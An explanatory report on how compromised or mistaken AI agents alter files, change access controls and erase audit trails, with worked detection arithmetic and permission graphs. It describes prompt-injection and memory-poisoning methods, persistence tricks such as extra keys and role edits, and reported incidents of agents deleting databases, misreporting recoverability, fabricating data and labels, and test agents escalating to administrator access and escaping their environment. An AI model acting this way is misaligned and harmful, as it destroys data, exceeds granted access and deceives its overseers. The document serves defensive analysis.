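# Damage from compromised AI agents: altered files, changed access controls and deleted audit trails

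## Agents, permissions and records: the background

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a database or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, handle purchasing and maintain servers. Agents need access to the systems they work on, so an agent that updates contracts must have permission to edit them. An attacker who takes control of the agent gets the same access.

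An attacker who has compromised an agent can make it alter or destroy files and records. This harms their integrity, the property that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. The agent may also be able to change access controls, the accounts, roles, permissions and keys that determine who may read or change what. It may also be able to delete or falsify the audit trail, the time-ordered record that organisations keep so they can later check who did what to which system. Investigators would look there for evidence of altered files and changed permissions, so losing the trail makes both much harder to find.

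### What an agent is made of

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent as one or more generative AI models plus scaffolding, the surrounding software through which a model can use tools. The model by itself only produces text. When that text contains a tool request, such as running a command or changing a table row, the scaffolding makes the call and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Most agents also have a memory, which may hold notes from earlier sessions or searchable documents. To use other systems, agents need credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity).

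When an AI agent sends a command to a database, the database checks the agent's credential and permissions, then runs or refuses the command. It has no access to the model's reasons for sending it. A well-behaved model makes damage less likely, but the agent's permissions limit how much damage is possible. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells developers to consider the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

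The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. Organisations often fail to do this. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government agencies, gives the examples of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It can also be hard to tell in advance how much a permission allows. Fadilpašić's *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (2026) reported a demonstration on Google's AI platform in which researchers needed a single edit permission, and one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

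### How an attacker takes control

A compromised agent is one whose instructions, tools, memory or credentials an attacker controls, wholly or in part.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where an agent will read it and follow it as an instruction. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. This works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts what comes next, with nothing to mark which part is a command and which is data. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data separate. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix.

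Injected text can outlast the conversation if the agent saves it to memory. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that separate research teams demonstrated four attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026, one of which was memory poisoning. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the problem can spread when a compromised agent writes false material into a shared knowledge base. Other agents take it into their own memories, and some write it back.

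A malicious tool or software component lets an attacker operate within the agent's normal work. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and Kong and colleagues cite research in which attackers hid instructions in both the descriptions and the tools' code. Attackers can also publish a harmful tool under a name similar to that of a legitimate one.

An attacker with a stolen credential can call the other systems directly under the agent's name, so the model has no chance to refuse. Keys that never expire, or that several agents share, make the theft easier and more useful. Attackers can also use prompt injection to steal credentials. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs on Amazon's platform for company agents, in which a prompt injection made one public agent give up its temporary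 cloud credentials. The platform's default role for that agent gave read, write and delete access to every other agent in the same account and region.

Finally, an authorised user may have bad intentions. This user does not need to break in, because the agent already accepts their requests. They can cause harm by requesting something they have no right to request but the agent's permissions allow. For example, an insider could ask a software-patching agent to clear the firewall logs as well.

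How easily prompt injection succeeds depends on the model and the test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. One fake marketing email, for example, told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Some attacks succeeded against each model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks work, because the attackers had seen the conversation beforehand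 and knew exactly which action to aim for.

Newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack worked on Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests by July 2026, and it trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses that those tests no longer found.

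Some attacks still succeed in harder tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, with goals such as ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. A single attempt now rarely works against the best models, but this gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying, and none against one who already has the agent's key.

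### Damage with no attacker

An agent can do unauthorised damage without being attacked. It may misread a vague request, or reach its goal in a way its developers did not want. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they force restarts. NIST lists this risk, in which an uncompromised model still threatens the integrity, confidentiality or availability of data, separately from attacks on models and from models with deliberately planted backdoors.

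A compromised agent and a mistaken one can do the same kinds of damage because they use the same tools. A delete command with a valid credential deletes the file, whether an attacker planted the command or the model misinterpreted the user's request. Kong and colleagues warn that attackers could use an agent with the right permissions to delete files, shut down systems, modify databases or set off a "cancel all orders" tool. An agent with those permissions could also do all of this without an attacker if it misinterpreted its task.

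An attacker who wants money will pick the most valuable records and want the changes to go unnoticed, while a mistaken agent tends to damage whatever its task touches. The contrast is imperfect because agents sometimes misreport their own actions. An accident is still good evidence of what an agent's permissions allow and how hard the damage is to repair, but it is weaker evidence of how long an attacker could stay hidden.

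### The 2026 guidance and its procurement agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out on 1 May 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the 30-page document together with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The document is the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on AI agents, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

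The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of linked agents and tools, and accountability. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until standards mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Most of the measures they recommend, such as preventing agents from writing to logs, come from ordinary security practice. Similarly, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among those who replied to NIST's request that the established principles still apply but need adapting to agents.

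The agencies illustrate each group of risks with a short hypothetical scenario. These scenarios show how the agencies think damage would happen but are not evidence of how often it does. In the scenario on privileges, an organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests, which lead it to modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

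The agencies call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. The name comes from a story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turned users' code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost when the compiler wrote its output there.

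Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its user and its own licence to write in the directory. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Under that system, the compiler would have written debugging output only with a token from the user, and the user had none for the billing file.

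The procurement agent is in the same position as the compiler, with its own power over contracts and payments and a stream of requests from tools, vendors and other agents. David C argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably tell a request from the material it is reading. Controls outside the model should therefore limit what the agent can do. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The procurement agent's job combines reading vendors' messages with approving payments, so an organisation that followed this rule would have to divide the job between at least two agents. The six agencies also recommend separate agents for separate functions.

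### The procurement agent in numbers

The agencies' scenario contains no figures, so these are invented. The procurement agent can edit 20,000 contract records and write to its own logs. It makes 150 genuine edits a day, each to a different record. An attacker controls it for 12 days and alters 40 other records while the genuine edits continue as usual.

Over the 12 days the agent makes 12 × 150 = 1,800 genuine edits. Adding the attacker's 40 brings the total to 1,840 changed records, about 2.2% of them changed by the attacker. This adds three or four edits to a day with 150, few enough to pass for a slightly busy day. All 1,840 changes came from the same agent under a valid credential. If an auditor draws 50 of the changed records at random and compares each with the vendor's signed copy, the chance that the sample contains none of the attacker's 40 is about one in three. A complete log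 could narrow the search to edits that no purchase request explains, but the attacker can use the agent to rewrite that log too.

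## How files and records are altered or destroyed

An agent can destroy records openly or alter them silently. If it removes something people use, such as a database or the contents of a disk, they usually notice within hours because a system stops working. If it instead falsifies a detail, such as a bank account number, a contract term or a line of code, the record still opens and the programs that read it still run, so nobody has an obvious reason to check it.

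Deletion and silent alteration also require different repairs. After a deletion, the owner knows what is missing and needs a copy of it. If records were silently altered, the owner may have plenty of copies but not know which records are wrong, or how old a copy must be to predate the change.

### From an instruction to a false record

Suppose an attacker wants the procurement agent in the agencies' scenario to redirect a vendor's payments. The attacker emails an invoice with a hidden instruction to update the vendor's bank details. The agent reads the invoice, and its model produces a request to write a new account number into the vendor's record. The scaffolding sends this request to the database, which accepts the agent's credential and replaces the old number. If the database keeps no earlier versions, it no longer holds the correct number.

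Ordinary work then spreads the error. The payment program reads the false account number and sends the next payment to the attacker. An accountant who compares the payment with the vendor's record finds a match, because both contain the false number. Other agents may copy the number into their own notes. The fraud may go unnoticed until the vendor asks for its money, and correcting the record then will not recover the payment or fix the copies.

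An altered line of code can spread in a similar way. If reviewers miss it, a build program includes it in the finished software, and an update service installs it on customers' machines as part of a genuine product.

The permission check confirms that this agent may make this kind of edit, but it doesn't verify the new number. Even an intact audit trail shows only a routine edit, so a security team looking for failed logins or unknown users will find neither.

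### A deletion with a valid key

The same thing happens with destructive requests. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small software company, without any attacker involved. Car rental firms depended on that database and use the company's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles.

Both companies involved published first-hand accounts. Jer Crane gave the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

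According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required a key to Railway's programming interface, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the production data was gone nine seconds later.

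Abdelwahab explains that the command carried a valid key, so Railway's system handled it exactly like a command from a developer or an automated deployment script. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account. An attacker who found the same file could have sent the same command and then deleted other volumes.

Crane wrote that every Railway key gave full control, but Abdelwahab lists keys that work only for one workspace or project, and says that Railway's process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS had a key with far more power than its purpose required. A key limited to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion.

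Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane reported that the volume's backups disappeared with it, and that the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the command made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane's post was bleaker because it came before the recovery. Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduced a message of 27 April in which Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that both companies said it was back.

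The deletion still did damage in the meantime. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. After PocketOS restored the old copy, its newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. An open deletion can therefore also leave false records, because other systems keep acting on information that no longer matches the database.

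Railway knew of the danger before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, a 2026 thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the incident. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through its website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the 48-hour period to both.

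Crane also lists earlier cases in which users blamed Cursor for destroying files, including one user's dissertation. These cases are worth checking, but Crane reports them second-hand, and they cannot show how often such deletions happen.

### False statements about the damage

An agent's account of what it did can be wrong, and believing that account can make the damage worse. In a well-known case from July 2025, which also involved no attacker, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. SFist (2025) reported that, by Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to make no changes, and then fabricated reports and user data.

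Lemkin asked whether the data could be recovered. The agent answered that it had destroyed all earlier versions and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not cover databases. Lemkin corrected this in a post of 19 July, reproduced in the AI Incident Database: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." A user who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data. The Stack (2025) quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options.

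The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent produced what Crane called a written confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. Such statements are weak evidence about causes. A language model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, so it may produce a plausible story when asked for one. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which fits the known facts. The command itself is better evidence, and Crane and Abdelwahab both published it.

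Fabricated user data like that in Lemkin's case can make deleted records harder to detect. An empty database causes errors that people notice, but one filled with invented customers may pass a simple check that it has the expected number of rows. An attacker could exploit this by having a compromised agent replace genuine records with false ones and report that nothing is missing.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company responded by automatically separating development databases from production databases, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

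### An attack that failed because of a syntax error

Also in July 2025, an attacker tried to make Amazon's coding agent, Amazon Q, wipe computers. Developers use the agent through an extension to a popular code editor. According to a security notice from AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, the attacker used an access token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

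According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the added code was supposed to start the Amazon Q agent on the developer's machine and prompt it to produce commands that would wipe the machine and the developer's cloud resources. Tom's Hardware quotes some of the commands named in the prompt, which shut down cloud servers, delete stored files and remove user accounts. These commands used the profiles on the developer's machine, so the cloud service would have received the requests with the developer's valid credentials.

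AWS found that the malicious code reached users but could not run because of a syntax error, and that it changed no customer environments. *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database's official record of the flaw, describes the code as inert because the error stopped it from calling the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon appears to have removed the prompt on 18 July, five days after the attacker added it and five days before the first press report.

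This is good evidence that an attacker can put destructive instructions for an agent into an official release, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have followed them, because the prompt never reached the model. The attack also combined both kinds of damage. The attacker succeeded in silently altering a source file, which was meant to make the agents running the software carry out open destruction.

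### Agents that stopped short of deleting anything

Some agents have had the chance to destroy data but have not done so. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face found that the agents made their destructive cloud calls only as dry runs, in which the cloud service checks whether a request would succeed but does not carry it out.

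This counts against the idea that an agent that gets into a system will go on to wreck it, but no attacker was directing these agents, and they had a different goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) traces the incident to difficult problems in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and deleting Hugging Face's data would have done little to solve them. An extortionist would have more reason to send the real deletion commands, and could use dry runs first to learn which deletions the stolen permissions allow.

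### How often agents destroy data in tests

AI companies now test models for destructive behaviour before release, and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. Nearly all of these tests involve no attacker. The results vary widely because some tests are designed to elicit destructive behaviour while others use ordinary tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that places a user's own changes and data in the way of a task and checks whether the model finishes the task without overwriting them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for the older GPT-5.5. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. When the model also had to get the task right, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. Sol was therefore no safer than GPT-5.5 on this test, although OpenAI had trained it to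 avoid overwrites without the extra cautious prompts used for earlier models.

OpenAI also ran what it calls a deployment simulation on its employees' past coding tasks. It kept each conversation up to a certain point and had the new model produce the next turn, while another model imitated the tools' responses. A monitor graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found more grade 3 actions from Sol than from GPT-5.5, though it described the absolute rates as low.

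During real internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. After release, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 also wiped "a handful" of users' home directories, the folders that hold their personal files. The model was trying to change the setting that tells programs where this folder is, but deleted the folder's contents by mistake. These users had given it full access without a sandbox, a restricted environment that would have contained the damage.

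Newer models did better. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Astra took a destructive action in 0.0% of tests, compared with 2.9% for Sol. When the models were also given a policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rate was 0.0% for both. In a new deployment simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) at grade 3 or above.

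Those flags cover every kind of serious misconduct, so the rate for destroying data alone is lower. Still, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day at Astra's rate would get about six such flags daily. Astra may also behave differently outside tests, since its reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags than Sol, so the awareness probably does not explain the whole improvement.

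Anthropic's models have also improved. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS case) and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's June 2026 card for the later Mythos 5 says that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that this model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

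The results cannot be compared between companies because each uses its own tests. They are also weak evidence about compromised agents, since a model that rarely deletes data by mistake may still follow a planted instruction to do so. A separate benchmark from Gray Swan tests planted instructions whose goals include destroying data, stealing it and making unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports that attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. These figures combine all the attackers' goals, so the success rate for destruction alone could be higher or lower.

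### Silent changes in tests

Models have also made false records in tests and internal use when no attacker was involved. OpenAI describes a case in which Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although its reasoning showed that it knew this was untrue. The program that supposedly did the calculation had been given the expected answer.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, measured similar behaviour with data labels, the tags that identify what each item in a dataset is. In a simulated study of the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. OpenAI reports in Astra's card that a near-final version of Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. In some of the follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or did not correct them. It falsified no labels in a further 20,000 runs in which the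 prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would tamper with other people's software. It gave the model very hard hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the challenge, including by contributing malicious code and creating fake identities to deceive the developers. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not tell how likely it would be to attack a real project. These attacks resemble the one on Amazon Q, except that the model chose them as a way to finish its task.

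Monitoring is also less effective against silent changes. OpenAI found that a monitor can usually recognize highly destructive actions even without access to the agent's reasoning. Subtler misconduct can look the same as an honest mistake. A command that deletes a production database is easy to spot, but a wrong digit in a bank account number could be a typing error.

None of the real incidents described above is a confirmed case of a compromised agent silently changing a company's business records. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the victim of a successful one would not know to report it.

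### Finding 40 altered records among 20,000

In the running example, the procurement agent manages 20,000 contract records and an attacker has altered 40 of them. That is 0.2%, or one in 500. Suppose an auditor who knows nothing about the attack picks records at random and compares each with the vendor's signed copy. Each check has a 99.8% chance of finding an unaltered record. The probability that *n* checks find at least one altered record is therefore

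1 − 0.998ⁿ

With 200 checks, the chance of finding at least one altered record is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 1,500 checks. The formula treats every check as an independent draw from all 20,000 records, so an auditor who never picks the same record twice needs slightly fewer, about 1,440.

Finding one altered record also doesn't identify the others. A random sample of 1,500 records would contain three of the 40 on average. That would show that something is wrong, but 37 false contracts would remain in use. To have a 50% chance of finding all 40, the auditor would have to check about 19,660 records. An attacker who altered only one valuable contract would be even less likely to be caught, since a random sample of 200 records would have a 1% chance of including it.

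Hashes make the search much easier. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file or record. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly changes it. Suppose the company calculated a hash for every record just before the attack and stored this baseline where the agent could not change it. After the attack, a program recalculates all 20,000 hashes and compares them with the baseline. It finds 1,840 differences, which include all 40 altered records.

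The comparison doesn't separate those 40 from the 1,800 records the agent edited legitimately, so someone still has to check the 1,840 against signed contracts or purchase requests. But about one in 46 is false, compared with one in 500 before, so the same formula gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record after 137 checks.

| Method | Records a person checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
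| Random check of all records | 200 | 33% chance of finding at least one altered record |
| Random check of all records | About 1,500 | 95% chance of finding at least one |
| Hash comparison, then a random check of changed records | 137 | 95% chance of finding at least one |
| Hash comparison, then a check of every changed record | 1,840 | Finds all 40 |

At five minutes per check, checking all 1,840 changed records takes about 153 hours, and checking all 20,000 records takes about 1,670 hours. The table assumes that the signed copies are genuine and that the auditor recognises a false record when they see one.

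Hash comparison works best on files that should never change, such as signed contracts, because any difference is suspicious. It is harder to use on records that people and agents edit daily, because the company has to update the baseline hashes as it approves new versions. If the company updates them automatically after every edit, it records the attacker's changes as correct. The baseline can also include the attacker's changes if the company creates it after the attack has started or if the agent has permission to rewrite it.

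Such a comparison could miss a change like the one in the Amazon Q attack. Before Amazon discovered the attack, a downloaded copy of the extension would have matched the official release, because the official release contained the malicious code. RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, a copy of the vulnerability record, gives the hash of the malicious version, so administrators can now check whether they have it installed.

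## How access controls are changed, and why the changes outlast the agent

Shutting down a compromised agent stops it from altering more records, but it doesn't cancel the permissions the agent granted. An attacker who used the agent to create an account can still log in the next day and continue the attack.

Systems store access controls as data, so an agent with permission to edit them can change them as easily as it changes a contract. An improper permission can do more damage than a false contract because it can expose every record it covers until someone removes it.

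### The forms of change

The simplest change is a new account. The attacker has the agent create one with an ordinary name and a password the attacker knows. Large companies have thousands of accounts, many used by programs instead of people, so one more can easily go unnoticed.

An attacker can also gain access through roles. Companies usually attach permissions to a role, such as "finance staff", and then assign people to it. The agent could add the attacker's account to a powerful role, or add permissions to a role the account already has. A reviewer who checks only the list of members would miss the added permissions, because the list would be unchanged.

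New keys are harder to notice because many services let one account hold several. If the agent creates an extra key for a real employee's account, the attacker gets that employee's access while the employee keeps working as usual. Changing the employee's password often leaves the key valid.

Changes to sharing and network settings can let people in without a new account. An agent might make a private folder readable by anyone with the link, or open a firewall to outside traffic. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which involved no attacker, agents enrolled an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network, which got them past network protections around the company's source code.

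Finally, an agent can lock out legitimate users by deleting their accounts, cancelling their keys or removing them from roles. People notice this quickly, but if the agent has locked out the administrators, they can't log in to repair the damage. The malicious prompt in the Amazon Q attack included commands of this kind.

### Permissions as a graph

A graph of permissions makes it easier to see why these changes last. Each node is an identity, a role or a resource. An arrow from one node to another means the first can use the second, and a node can reach everything on the paths of arrows that start from it.

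Suppose the procurement agent belongs to a finance role, which gives access to the contract records and the payment system. The company also has an old account from a contractor who has left. The account still works but has no permissions, and an attacker knows its password. These are the five nodes, with three arrows between them:

- procurement agent → finance role
- finance role → contract records
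- finance role → payment system

The agent's job includes adding new finance staff to the role, so it has permission to edit the membership list. The attacker uses prompt injection to make it add one more arrow:

- contractor account → finance role

| Starting point | Can reach before the change | Can reach after the change | Can reach after the agent's shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Finance role, contract records, payment system | The same three | Nothing |
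| Contractor account | Nothing | Finance role, contract records, payment system | The same three |

Shutting down the agent removes its node and its arrow to the finance role. The path from the contractor account to the payment system doesn't pass through the agent, so it remains. To close it, someone has to find and delete the added arrow or disable the contractor account. Deleting the finance role would also work, but every accountant would lose access too.

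The effect of an added arrow depends on what lies at both ends. Suppose the arrow runs from *u* to *w*, that *a* other nodes can already reach *u*, and that *w* can reach *b* other nodes. The number of new connections between a starting point and something it can reach is then at most

(*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1)

In the example, no other node can reach the contractor account and the finance role leads to two resources, so the arrow adds 1 × 3 = 3 connections. If ten identities could already use the contractor account and the role led to 200 resources, one arrow could add as many as 11 × 201 = 2,211 connections.

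The graph also has to include permission to change permissions. An account with no access to payments can give itself that access with one command if it has the right to add itself to the finance role. A review that lists only what each account can open today would make that account look harmless.

### Stale permissions and trust between agents

Even a correct graph can differ from what a running system allows. Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts and then reuse the result. If an administrator removes the procurement agent's access to payments at ten o'clock, an agent that started at eight may be able to keep making payments until someone restarts it.

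The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical customer support agent. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on its saved authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check for every request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

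The agencies recommend checking identity and permission for each request at a central decision point. For high-impact actions, they recommend credentials that the system issues only when needed. Temporary credentials also limit the harm if someone forgets to cancel them, because a key that expires after 15 minutes stops working on its own. However, agents then depend on the central service, so an outage could stop all of them, and an attacker who controlled the service could approve any request.

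Trust between agents can give one agent access that no permission list shows. If a billing agent carries out whatever a support agent asks, anyone who controls the support agent can use the billing agent's permissions. A useful access graph therefore needs an arrow from the support agent to the billing agent, even though the support agent has no billing credential.

Agents can also start sub-agents and pass work to them, and the agencies warn that operators can't always see these chains. A sub-agent with its own credential may keep running after the agent that started it has stopped. To shut down the whole operation, an organisation needs a record of which agents started which others and what permissions they passed on.

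### What OpenAI's agents changed on OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes in detail how agents changed access controls on real systems. No attacker was directing them. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, including ExploitGym, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Some tasks may have been impossible, because no model had solved 198 of the 898 across many attempts. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

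The board was on an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory software. OpenAI used the server to supply agents with software packages without giving them direct internet access. Many test runs shared a credential meant for downloading packages from it.

#### 26 June to 7 July

On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the server to turn this ordinary access into administrator access. According to OpenAI's timeline, they had an administrator token (a temporary credential) at 20:15 UTC and created administrator accounts at 20:28 and 20:37. The report's main text mentions only one lasting account. Either way, administrator access no longer depended on the original token.

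Over the next eight days, agents installed plugins that let them run commands on the server as the Artifactory service. They shared credentials and the results of their commands on the message board, so an agent in one test could use what an agent in another had found.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The agents' heavy use of the server made it unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account, the plugins and changed settings. The outage led them to the account, so agents that used the server less heavily might have kept their access for longer.

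On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. OpenAI stopped giving new test runs the shared credential and blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

#### 8 to 19 July

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. On 9 July they obtained access tokens valid for a year, but these gave only anonymous access, and the agents' later attempts to become administrators failed. OpenAI's repairs had therefore closed the June route to administrator rights but had not stopped agents from using the server to reach the internet.

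On 13 July, during the same days as the Hugging Face intrusion, agents used a different, previously unknown flaw to steal the server's signing key. The server accepted access tokens signed with this key, so anyone who had it could make new administrator tokens without creating an account. The agents made one and used it to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

Six days later, agents in another test run found the key. They were running a different internal model and had taken no part in the theft. Earlier agents had left the key material, along with code for making tokens, in a part of the server's storage that was readable without logging in. The new agents used the key to make a new administrator token, which the server accepted.

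In the permission graph, the stolen key has its own arrow to the administrator role, so deleting an account, cancelling one token or shutting down the agents that stole the key does not remove the key's access. That access ends only when the server stops trusting the key. The clean-up of 5 and 6 July could not have prevented this reuse, because the theft came a week later.

#### 19 and 20 July

On 19 July, the agents' access grew well beyond the package server. Agents gained administrator control of a cluster of cloud machines and used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. These included keys for the package server and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public load balancers, which accept internet traffic and pass it to internal machines. This potentially exposed a limited part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet.

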